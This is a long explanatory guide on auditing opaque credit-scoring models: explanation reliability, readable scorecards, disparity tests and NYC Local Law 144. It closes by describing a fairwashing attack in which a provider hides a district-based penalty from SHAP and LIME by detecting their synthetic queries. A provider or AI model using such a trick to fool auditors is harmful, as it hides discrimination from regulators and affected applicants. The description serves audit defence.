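Even if the reason stays the same through all these changes, an auditor can learn from it how the model treats other people only if the explanation is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. This means that the models that fit both the score of 571 and the explanation must be less complex, as a group, than those that fit the score alone.

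The authors measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is high if the group can fit random noise. Take n other applicants and toss a coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model g in the group whose outputs follow the coin tosses best:

Rad = average over coin tosses of [ max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

If almost every pattern of coin tosses fits at least one remaining model, the auditor still can't tell how the real model treats those n people. An explanation can rule out infinitely many models and still fail this test, because the remaining models may be just as varied.

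A gradient explanation fails for smooth functions in general because it describes the function's slope at only one point. For example, it might show that an applicant's score falls at a rate of 9 points per additional 1,000 euros of debt when the debt is 18,400 euros. A smooth function can have exactly this slope at 18,400 euros and bend in any direction a few euros away. A counterfactual adds the model's output at one more point, such as a debt of 14,900 euros, but barely constrains the function elsewhere.

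SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth because it calculates its shares from averages. In the first column of the table above, the risk with debt alone was 0.16, averaged over other people's incomes. One model could predict 0.16 for everyone with that debt, while another could predict 0.02 for half and 0.30 for the other half. If the other averages are the same, SHAP gives this applicant identical shares under both models. With the limit at 0.15, however, the first model rejects everyone with that debt and the second rejects only half.

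Facts about the model, such as shallow trees or a limit on how fast the score can change, make these explanations informative again. For gradients, the slope and the curvature must both be small. For a counterfactual, suppose the provider guarantees that the score never changes by more than 10 points per 1,000 euros of debt. The applicant scored 571 with a debt of 18,400 euros, so with everything else the same, any debt between 15,500 and 18,400 would still have led to a refusal. A debt of 14,900 would have scored 602, so 15,100 would still have reached the required 600. The cutoff therefore lies between 15,100 and 15,500 euros. Without the guarantee, the auditor would know the outcome only at the two debts tested.

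Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" without such extra facts, and they find it hard to imagine that these explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act.

A defender of the methods could reply that nobody scores loans with an arbitrary function. Training favours fairly regular models, and providers often limit the depth of their trees. The nearest-neighbour results support this. When the better tools named four features, the complex models also refused about 96% of the applicants who matched on them, compared with 67% for random features, so those explanations were informative about other people. The defender could add that the applicant only wants to know whether the lender had her debt right and whether less debt would have helped, and that a checked counterfactual tells her this without describing the whole model.

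The reply works for the applicant but only partly for the auditor. Blattner and Spiess learned how the models treated similar people by running them on thousands of real records, which an auditor who has only the explanation can't do. "Meaningless" is too strong a word for a true statement about one refusal, but it fairly describes refusal letters as evidence about the next applicant when a regulator has no tests and no facts about the model.

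### Whether explanations help the people who read them

An accurate explanation can still have a bad effect on the person who uses it. A loan officer who reviews refusals is supposed to catch mistakes, such as a debt that a credit bureau recorded twice. An explanation that lists "existing debt" might prompt the officer to check that figure, or it might make the score look well founded, so that the officer checks less. Tests of the model's behaviour can't show which happens.

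Developers of explanation methods seldom check whether the explanations are reliable. Rawal and colleagues report that of about 300 papers proposing new methods, one in seven included a study with users, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. They also cite several user studies indicating that an explanation is useful in practice mainly if it helps people predict what the model will do. Prediction is a sensible aim for an auditor, but the loan officer also needs to recognize which refusals are wrong, and could predict every refusal correctly without doing so.

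A lender can test whether explanations help its loan officers catch errors by running a controlled trial. It might take 100 past refusals and plant an error, such as a doubled debt, in 20 of them. It then randomly assigns officers to see the score alone, the score with its real explanation, or the score with an explanation copied from a different applicant. If the real explanations help, officers who see them will catch more of the 20 errors than officers who see only the score, without overturning more of the correct refusals. If officers accept refusals just as readily with copied explanations as with real ones, they are trusting the explanations without getting useful information from them.

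### A checklist for the auditor

The auditor should run these checks on a few hundred refusals, including many close to the cutoff, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

1. **Vary the comparison group.** Recalculate the reasons against all applicants and against those at or just above the pass mark. If the main reason changes, the letter should normally give both reasons.
2. **Retrain the model.** Ask the provider for attributions from about 25 retrained versions. Where two features often change places, check whether one reason code accurately covers both.
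3. **Compare methods.** Run a second method that answers the same question with the same comparison group. Count agreement on individual features as well as on reason codes, since broad codes can conceal real differences.
4. **Change the named feature.** Give the feature a value typical of approved applicants, keep everything else the same, and send the application again to the version that made the decision. Do the same with a random feature and with the one most closely correlated with it. If the named feature moves the score no more than these do, the reason has little support. The auditor should also try the named features together, because a model may react only when several change at once.
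5. **Record what failed.** Keep the model version, the method and its settings, the comparison group, the number of refusals tested and every failure, including those the lender later corrected. A report that lists only successful checks doesn't tell a regulator how often the letters are wrong.

How the lender should respond depends on how the explanation fails. If only the order of two reasons is unstable, the lender can change the letter. If the score doesn't change when the stated reason does, the lender shouldn't give that reason and should look for one the model did use. If this happens in a large share of refusals, rewriting the letters won't be enough, and the lender should ask whether it needs an opaque model for these decisions.

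## Deciding whether to use a readable model instead

A lender that can't trust the reasons in its refusal letters could replace the opaque model with a readable one, whose arithmetic people can follow from the application to the score. Researchers call such models interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models. She calls the common assumption that they are generally less accurate a myth.

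### Rudin's argument

Rudin points out that a perfectly accurate explanation of a model would do everything the model does, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one loan applicant in ten, a lender doesn't know which applicants. This argument counts against explanations that imitate a whole model, but it is weaker against a counterfactual, which states what change to an application would have changed the decision. The lender can check that by running the model again.

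She also gives practical reasons that apply even when an explanation is accurate. A judge has to combine a COMPAS score with the facts of the case, and many judges may not know that the score ignores how serious the current charge is. Staff also have to fill in more than 130 entries for COMPAS, and if they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. That would fall to 26% with thirty entries and 4% with four.

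Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. When she helped predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as opaque ones on that data, and one of them won a prize.

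Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this doesn't show that three rules can match the best learned model.

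Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on the data is close to the best. Loan records are limited, so many different models may fit them about equally well, as retraining experiments also suggest. Rudin conjectures that a larger and more varied set is more likely to include a simple model, but this doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset. Even when one does, finding it can be computationally hard.

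### Scorecards, short trees and additive models

Suppose the lender replaces the bought model with this invented scorecard, in which everyone starts with 330 points:

| Feature | Points available | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt (euros) | Under 5,000: 95; 5,000–14,999: 69; 15,000–24,999: 38; 25,000 or more: 10 | 18,400 | 38 |
| Missed payments in two years | None: 110; one: 64; two or more: 15 | One | 64 |
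| Yearly income (euros) | Under 24,000: 55; 24,000–33,999: 88; 34,000 or more: 120 | 31,000 | 88 |
| Years of credit history | Under 3: 25; 3–7: 51; 8 or more: 75 | 5 | 51 |

The total is 330 + 38 + 64 + 88 + 51 = 571, so the lender refuses. The applicant can see from the card which changes would reverse the decision. A debt below 15,000 euros would raise the score to 602, an income of 34,000 euros to 603 and a clean payment record to 617. Three more years of credit history would raise it only to 595.

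The lender can also find the reasons for the letter by comparing points, as the CFPB's commentary describes. It doesn't need software to estimate what the score would be without the debt, but it still has to choose the comparison group.

With a single short decision tree, the path that an application takes through the tests is the reason for a refusal. Rudin's three rules are a close relative called a rule list. The software that found them searches for the list that minimises this sum:

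share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

An additive model has one curve per feature:

score = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(income) + … + f₃₀(years of credit history)

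Here b is the starting value and each f is a curve that the lender can print and read. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves change in steps, so one more euro of debt can lower an applicant's score by 31 points at the 15,000 mark. Additive models with smoother curves avoid such jumps.

The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is a widely used additive model. Training cycles through the features many times, slightly correcting one feature's curve at each step. The explanation of a single prediction is exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes, because it lists the features' contributions, and the model calculates the prediction from their sum.

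Separate curves for each feature cannot show an effect that depends on two features together. In the earlier two-feature example, 0.14 of the predicted risk came from the combination of low income and high debt. An additive model can include a term for the pair, which the lender can print as a coloured grid. The lender can then report the 0.14 as a joint effect instead of splitting it between the two features, as SHAP does.

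### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model on 300 tabular datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. It has a term for every pair of features, and a version without these terms did less well. But with 30 features, the full model has 30 curves and 435 grids, far more than a loan officer could read.

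The same study suggests that additive models may handle unfamiliar cases better. The researchers removed one region of each dataset from the training records and tested the models on that region, as if a lender had trained a model without any middle-income borrowers who had large debts and then used it to assess them. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on 18 of 22 datasets. But two datasets account for more than 60% of the average advantage, and none of the tasks was a yes-or-no prediction such as loan default.

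In a study of heart disease screening based on survey answers, a readable model performed about as well as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for the readable model, an explainable boosting machine, and scores between 0.8430 and 0.8440 for four opaque models. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as negligible. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to produce predictions for 88,413 people, while the highest-scoring opaque model took about 19 minutes.

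The gap is larger in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets. A tuned explainable boosting machine had an Elo rating of 1,292 and LightGBM had 1,532, so LightGBM would be expected to win about 80% of their head-to-head comparisons. The difference in error was more modest. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% less than LightGBM, which implies that LightGBM had roughly 7% less error than the explainable boosting machine.

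Opaque models have improved since then. Some now learn from many other tables before they receive a company's own data. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a 95% win rate for one such model, Kumo-Tabular, on a TabArena leaderboard of 99 methods. *TabTune* (2025) estimates that pre-trained models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Yet the pre-trained model that came first in the heart study beat the additive model by only 0.001. A lender can't tell from a high rank across many datasets how much it would gain on its own data.

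Some reviews found no overall winner between readable and opaque models, but their results may not apply to a large lender. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) collected results on 430 datasets from 143 papers. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and neither had consistently lower reported errors. But the median dataset had only 1,400 records and seven features, and most of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer. Networks tended to do better with more records and more features, and a large lender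 has many of both.

For a credit model with thirty named features, a readable replacement would probably be slightly less accurate. The lender has to measure the difference on its own loans.

### Text, images and very many features

A scorecard can't process free text, such as a letter from an employer. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between readable and opaque models, and that large language models (LLMs) have ended that choice in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using a language model to read the documents and fill in a fixed set of variables, then using a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities, to draw the conclusion.

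A lender could similarly have a language model extract income from payslips and a scorecard make the decision. An auditor could then check each extracted figure against the document. This works less well for vague evidence, such as an employer's opinion of the applicant's prospects. Leonelli describes a design without testing it and considers translating language into variables an unsolved problem.

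For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The user can see which parts matched, but not why the network rated them as similar, so these models are less readable than a scorecard. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, extends her claim to the most difficult image benchmarks. It recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible".

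FinRegLab found that some machine-learning credit models are not much harder to understand than traditional ones, while others use hundreds or thousands of features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that a single decision tree becomes large and cumbersome with that many. FinRegLab also argues that more accurate models and new data could open credit to millions of people whom traditional models assess poorly. If that is right, choosing a simpler model means denying credit to some applicants who would have repaid.

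### When a readable model is still a bad one

A readable model may still be discriminatory, for example if a scorecard takes 40 points from everyone in a northern district. An auditor will find that rule more easily than they would in an opaque model, but someone still has to remove it and check whether other features act as proxies for the district.

A model can also have a readable form without being understandable. If one line of the card gives 38 points for a "stability index" that another vendor calculates, the applicant learns nothing from it, and the auditor has a second opaque model to examine. A provider can also keep a readable model secret. Rudin suspects secrecy often makes commercial sense, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves.

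There is little evidence on how well people understand these models, because researchers have mostly judged readability by a model's form. Kruschel and colleagues looked at properties such as the smoothness of curves, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used measures such as tree size in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. This favours short scorecards, but it doesn't show whether loan officers use them well.

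An additive model's curves show exactly how it calculates its predictions, but they can still mislead readers. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. One might show risk rising steadily with debt, while another shows a sudden jump at 15,000 euros. A loan officer who takes the jump for a fact about borrowers may be wrong.

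### What the company should show

Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban an opaque model wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The laws on refusal letters impose neither, but an auditor can use the weaker rule as a test of necessity. The company should show five things:

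1. **A serious attempt.** *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, adding complexity gradually and measuring what each step gains. The company should try several kinds, because Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of readable methods across 79 classification datasets. It should also tune them as carefully as the opaque model. Models that software forces to stay short took longer to train in that study, but the company pays this cost only when it trains a model.
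2. **A fair comparison.** Both models should predict the same loans, made after the training data ends, and the company should decide beforehand what difference it would treat as negligible. If the opaque model is far ahead, the auditor should check for leakage, where a feature gives away the answer. A count of debt collection calls, for example, may include calls made after the default. Neither model can be tested on people the lender refused, so the result covers only part of the market.
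3. **An effort to close the gap.** If the opaque model is better because it detects a pattern, such as the joint effect of debt and income, the company should try adding that pattern to the readable one.
4. **Proof that people can read it.** Loan officers should be able to work out the score for a new application and name a change that would reverse a refusal. If they can't, the company gains little from giving up accuracy.
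5. **The value of the remaining gain.** The company should state the difference in loans and money, and say which applicants benefit.

Suppose the lender compares the opaque model it bought with the scorecard on 20,000 later loans, taking the 16,000 that each rates as safest. Of these, 640 default with the opaque model and 672 with the scorecard. At an average loss of 5,000 euros per default, the opaque model saves 160,000 euros, if the difference is not due to chance. The lender has to weigh that saving against the provider's fees, the cost of checking explanations and the harm to applicants who receive a wrong reason. A lender that never built the scorecard cannot calculate the saving, and the auditor should report that the lender has not shown the opaque model to be necessary.

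## Testing decisions across many people

An auditor learns little about how a lender treats its other applicants from an explanation of one refusal, whether the lender keeps its opaque model or replaces it with a scorecard. To find out, the auditor can count decisions, compare refusal rates between groups and check whether chance could explain the difference. The auditor can run this outcome test without understanding the model.

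### Running an outcome test

1. **Choose the outcome.** For the lender this is usually approval, meaning a score of 600 or more, but the auditor could also compare loan sizes or interest rates.
2. **Choose the groups.** Discrimination law names some, such as sex and race. Other groupings can expose plain faults. If people who apply through the lender's phone app are approved far less often than people who apply at a branch, the app may be sending monthly income in the field for yearly income.
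3. **Choose the measure.** The auditor should also decide what size of difference would be a problem before seeing any results.
4. **Draw the sample.** It should contain all the decisions from a recent period or a random selection of them. Real decisions are safer than test queries, because a provider could answer an auditor differently from a customer.
5. **Compute the measure** for each group.
6. **State the uncertainty**, since another month's applicants would have produced slightly different rates.

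The simplest measure, the demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The impact ratio divides a group's approval rate by the highest approval rate of any group. If the lender approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the gap is 10 percentage points and group B's impact ratio is 0.75.

American agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact in hiring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that this four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

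A large gap in approval rates can pass the four-fifths rule while a small one fails it, because the rule uses the ratio. Approval rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points but pass with a ratio of 0.83, whereas rates of 4% and 3% differ by one point and fail. The ratio also changes if the auditor compares refusals instead of approvals. In the example, the lender refuses 60% of group A and 70% of group B, and 60 divided by 70 is 0.86. A report should therefore give the approval rates as well as the ratio.

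### Allowing for chance

The formula for the standard error of the gap is:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.96 above it. With 100 applicants per group, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the interval includes zero and the lender may be treating both groups alike. A similar formula gives the interval for the ratio:

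| Applicants per group | Interval for the gap of 10 points | Interval for the ratio of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 to 23 points | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6 to 14 points | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 9 to 11 points | 0.72 to 0.78 |

With 1,000 applicants per group, the auditor can be fairly confident that the gap is real, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

Small groups are the hardest to test. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that when auditors divide people by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age, fixed thresholds flag differences in small groups that are only noise, and can miss real differences in large groups. An auditor who runs 20 comparisons at the 95% confidence level should expect about one false alarm even if the model treats everyone alike.

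Ferrara proposes choosing the test by group size. For large groups, the auditor compares the gap with its standard error. For small groups, the auditor uses Bayesian inference, which combines the few observations with a stated assumption about likely rates. The method also identifies groups that are too small to support any finding. With 20 applicants per group and rates like these, a gap would have to reach about 29 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so "no disparity found" would be a misleading summary of such a test.

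In a very large sample, such as 100,000 applicants per group, a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant, even though it may be too small to matter.

### Comparing similar people and error rates

The gap between two groups' approval rates is not enough to show what caused it. Suppose a model approves 60% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed applicants in both groups. Half of group A's applicants are salaried, but only a quarter of group B's are, and the rest are self-employed. The model then approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and the whole gap comes from the different mix of employment.

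This clears the lender only if self-employed people really do repay less often. To find out, the auditor has to compare the lender's decisions with whether borrowers later repaid. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the usual definitions of fairness. Equalized odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved borrowers to repay in each group.

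A model usually cannot satisfy all these measures at once. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so its error rates are equal. It approves 760 people in group A (76%) and 620 in group B (62%). Of those approved, 95% repay in group A and 87% in group B. If the lender equalized the approval rates, the error rates would differ. The auditor has to decide which difference does more harm and state that decision in the report.

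Calculating error rates also requires knowing the outcomes. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that these are often unavailable when a model makes its predictions, so its accuracy can't be calculated then. Refused applicants never get a loan to repay, so the lender can compare default rates only among approved borrowers, preferably those who scored between 600 and 620. If group B's borrowers default less often than group A's in that band, the model is probably holding group B to a higher standard. An average over all borrowers is less reliable, because a group with many very safe borrowers will have few defaults even if both groups face the same standard.

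### When the model predicts the wrong thing

An audit's findings can depend heavily on which outcome the auditor chooses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial American health-risk model that helped select patients for extra care. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

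Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same, so a test based on cost would have found little wrong. The researchers instead compared the patients' health and found that, at the score that automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, partly because they had poorer access to care. The model correctly predicted this lower spending and therefore underestimated their needs. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

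The fault lay in the target, the quantity developers train a model to predict, so a more accurate prediction of cost would not have fixed it. A credit model can have the same problem. If its target is "the account went to a debt collector", and lenders used to call in collectors sooner in northern districts, the model will learn the lenders' habits as well as the borrowers' behaviour. The auditor should ask the provider exactly how the target is defined and repeat the test with another outcome, such as months in arrears.

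### Paired tests and proxies

In a paired test, the auditor copies a real application, changes one attribute, sends both versions to the same model and compares the scores. The auditor repeats this with a few hundred applications, then reports the average change in score and the number of decisions that flipped. Because everything else stays the same, any difference must come from the changed attribute, unless the model gives varying answers to identical applications. A paired test therefore needs far fewer cases than a comparison of groups.

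The simple version fails when the model uses a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. A credit model may have no ethnicity field for the auditor to change, yet subtract 40 points from everyone in a northern district. If 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live there, the first group loses 32 points on average and the second loses 8. Changing the district in paired applications reveals the 40-point deduction, but the auditor also needs to know what share of each group lives there to see which group loses more.

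Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes when AI plays a part in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Removing ZIP codes from a model may not be enough, because other features, such as the applicant's employer, can reveal much of the same information.

A more ambitious paired test would change everything about the applicant that would differ if they had belonged to another group. Popoola and Sheppard call this standard counterfactual fairness. An auditor can't tell from loan records whether the applicant would then have lived elsewhere or earned more. The test therefore depends on the auditor's theory of how group membership affects people's lives, and auditors with different theories will construct different pairs.

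Ferrara describes a test that avoids such a theory. The auditor computes SHAP values for many applicants and trains a second model to guess each person's group from those values alone. This can reveal a credit model that counts one feature in a group's favour and another against it, so that the approval rates balance. Ferrara regards better-than-chance guesses as proof that the credit model treats the groups differently. That seems too strong, because the second model could also beat chance if the groups have different incomes and the credit model uses income the same way for everyone. The result is more useful for deciding which features to examine.

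### When nobody recorded race or sex

Lenders often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. US lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, except in home lending. An auditor can estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but errors in the estimates distort the result. If the two groups are equally large and the auditor misclassifies a random 20% of each, approval rates of 40% and 30% appear as 38% and 32%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, and the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule. In practice the errors aren't random, so they can also exaggerate a gap.

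When only some records lack this information, the auditor can calculate how much they could matter. Gerchick and colleagues assume that all x people with missing data belong to the group in question. If the group has n known applicants, of whom s were approved, its true approval rate must then lie between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ approval rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose group B has 1,000 known applicants and 300 approvals, and another 200 applicants gave no race. If all 200 belonged to group B, its approval rate could range from 25%, if they were all denied, to 41.7%, if they were all approved. Compared with group A's 40%, that gives a ratio between 0.63 and 1.04. These are extreme cases, since the 200 are unlikely all to belong to one group, but the auditor can use them to check whether the conclusion depends on applicants whose race is unknown.

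### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish outcome tests of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) described it as the most developed audit mandate at the time. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the agency responsible, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

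An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply. Cen and Alur note that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

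For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview.

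For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other parts of the job market.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool because people give other criteria more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

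The published results may make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer, so withholding an audit may carry less risk than publishing it.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in that group, so this result conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to. The results were hard to connect to a particular employer because the rules allow auditors to pool data from several companies that use the same tool. Some audits relied on invented test data, and in one case a random number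 generator had produced the candidates' scores. In audits that disclosed how many people had no recorded race or sex, 28% of the ratios would have been below 0.8 if those people resembled the other applicants, and 70% could have been in the worst case.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the DCWP's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The DCWP had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

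The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, another firm that sells these audits. The agency declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

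The DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy emphasising the enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* provides for a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff could help the DCWP catch bad audits, but employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them would still be hard to find.

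### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender that finds a disparity should look for another model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller disparity. This search comes from American disparate impact law, which may allow a practice with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate business need, but not if a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. Lenders have less reason to search now that Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact. Illinois, however, now prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating.

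Because many models can fit the same loan records about equally well, the provider can train a range of candidates, for example by leaving out certain features or changing the target, and measure each one's accuracy and impact ratio. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Candidate | Defaults per 1,000 loans | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
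| Current model | 40 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Without district | 40 | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Without district, new target | 41 | 39% | 35% | 0.90 |
| Without district or income | 55 | 38% | 36% | 0.95 |

Dropping the district adds no defaults, so the lender would struggle to justify the current model. Changing the target as well adds one default per 1,000 loans, which the lender could reasonably accept. Dropping income adds 15, and it's debatable whether the higher ratio is worth that. The lender can't set a lower cutoff for group B, because it would be using race or sex directly, which ECOA prohibits.

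A provider that tries hundreds of candidate models will find some that look fair only by luck. Gerchick and colleagues mention the related risk of "discrimination-hacking", where someone picks the data or model that gives the most flattering figures. The auditor should ask how many models the provider tried, and measure the chosen one again on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

### Repeating the test

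A test result applies to one version of the model and one population of applicants, so every retrained version needs a new test.

The result can also change while the model stays the same. In the earlier example, the model approved 60% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If an advertising campaign attracts more self-employed people from group B, so that only a tenth of the group's applicants are salaried, the group's approval rate falls from 30% to 24% and the impact ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.60.

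The auditor can separate the two causes by running the new version on the old applicants, which isolates the effect of retraining, and then on recent applicants. Local Law 144's yearly audits rarely allow this. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a changed ratio came from a new tool or new applicants.

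The lender should also repeat the test when it moves the cutoff or enters a new market, and at fixed intervals in between. Mougan Navarro proposes an earlier warning that doesn't require waiting for loans to be repaid. The lender trains a second model to distinguish the feature attributions of new applicants from those of the training data. If the second model can do so, the lending model is responding to a different mix of circumstances, and the lender has a reason to run the full test early.

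## Guarding against manipulation of the audit

Outcome tests and explanation checks work only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that expects to fail may supply misleading explanations, change its answers to the auditor's queries, or pass the audit with one model and then switch to another. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company uses selected explanations, data or answers to present a discriminatory model as fair.

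Suppose the credit model takes 40 points from everyone in a northern district, and the provider wants to keep the deduction but hide it from the auditor.

### Models built to fool SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME rely on altered applications, many of which describe people who could not exist. In 2020 Slack and co-authors used this weakness to build models that hide their bias from both methods. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, describe the attack and repeat part of it. With the credit model, the provider would:

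1. Make altered copies of real applications, the way SHAP or LIME does.
2. Train a second model, the detector, to tell the copies from the real applications.
3. Put the detector in front of the credit model. If an application looks real, the system applies the 40-point deduction. If it looks artificial, the system uses a harmless model that ignores the district.

Real northern applicants still lose 40 points. The explanation software mostly measures the harmless model, so it gives the district little or no weight.

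Slack's team tested this on data about reoffending, violent crime and credit, with race or gender as the sensitive feature. For the openly biased models, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked that feature first. For the disguised models, both methods attributed the importance to unrelated features instead.

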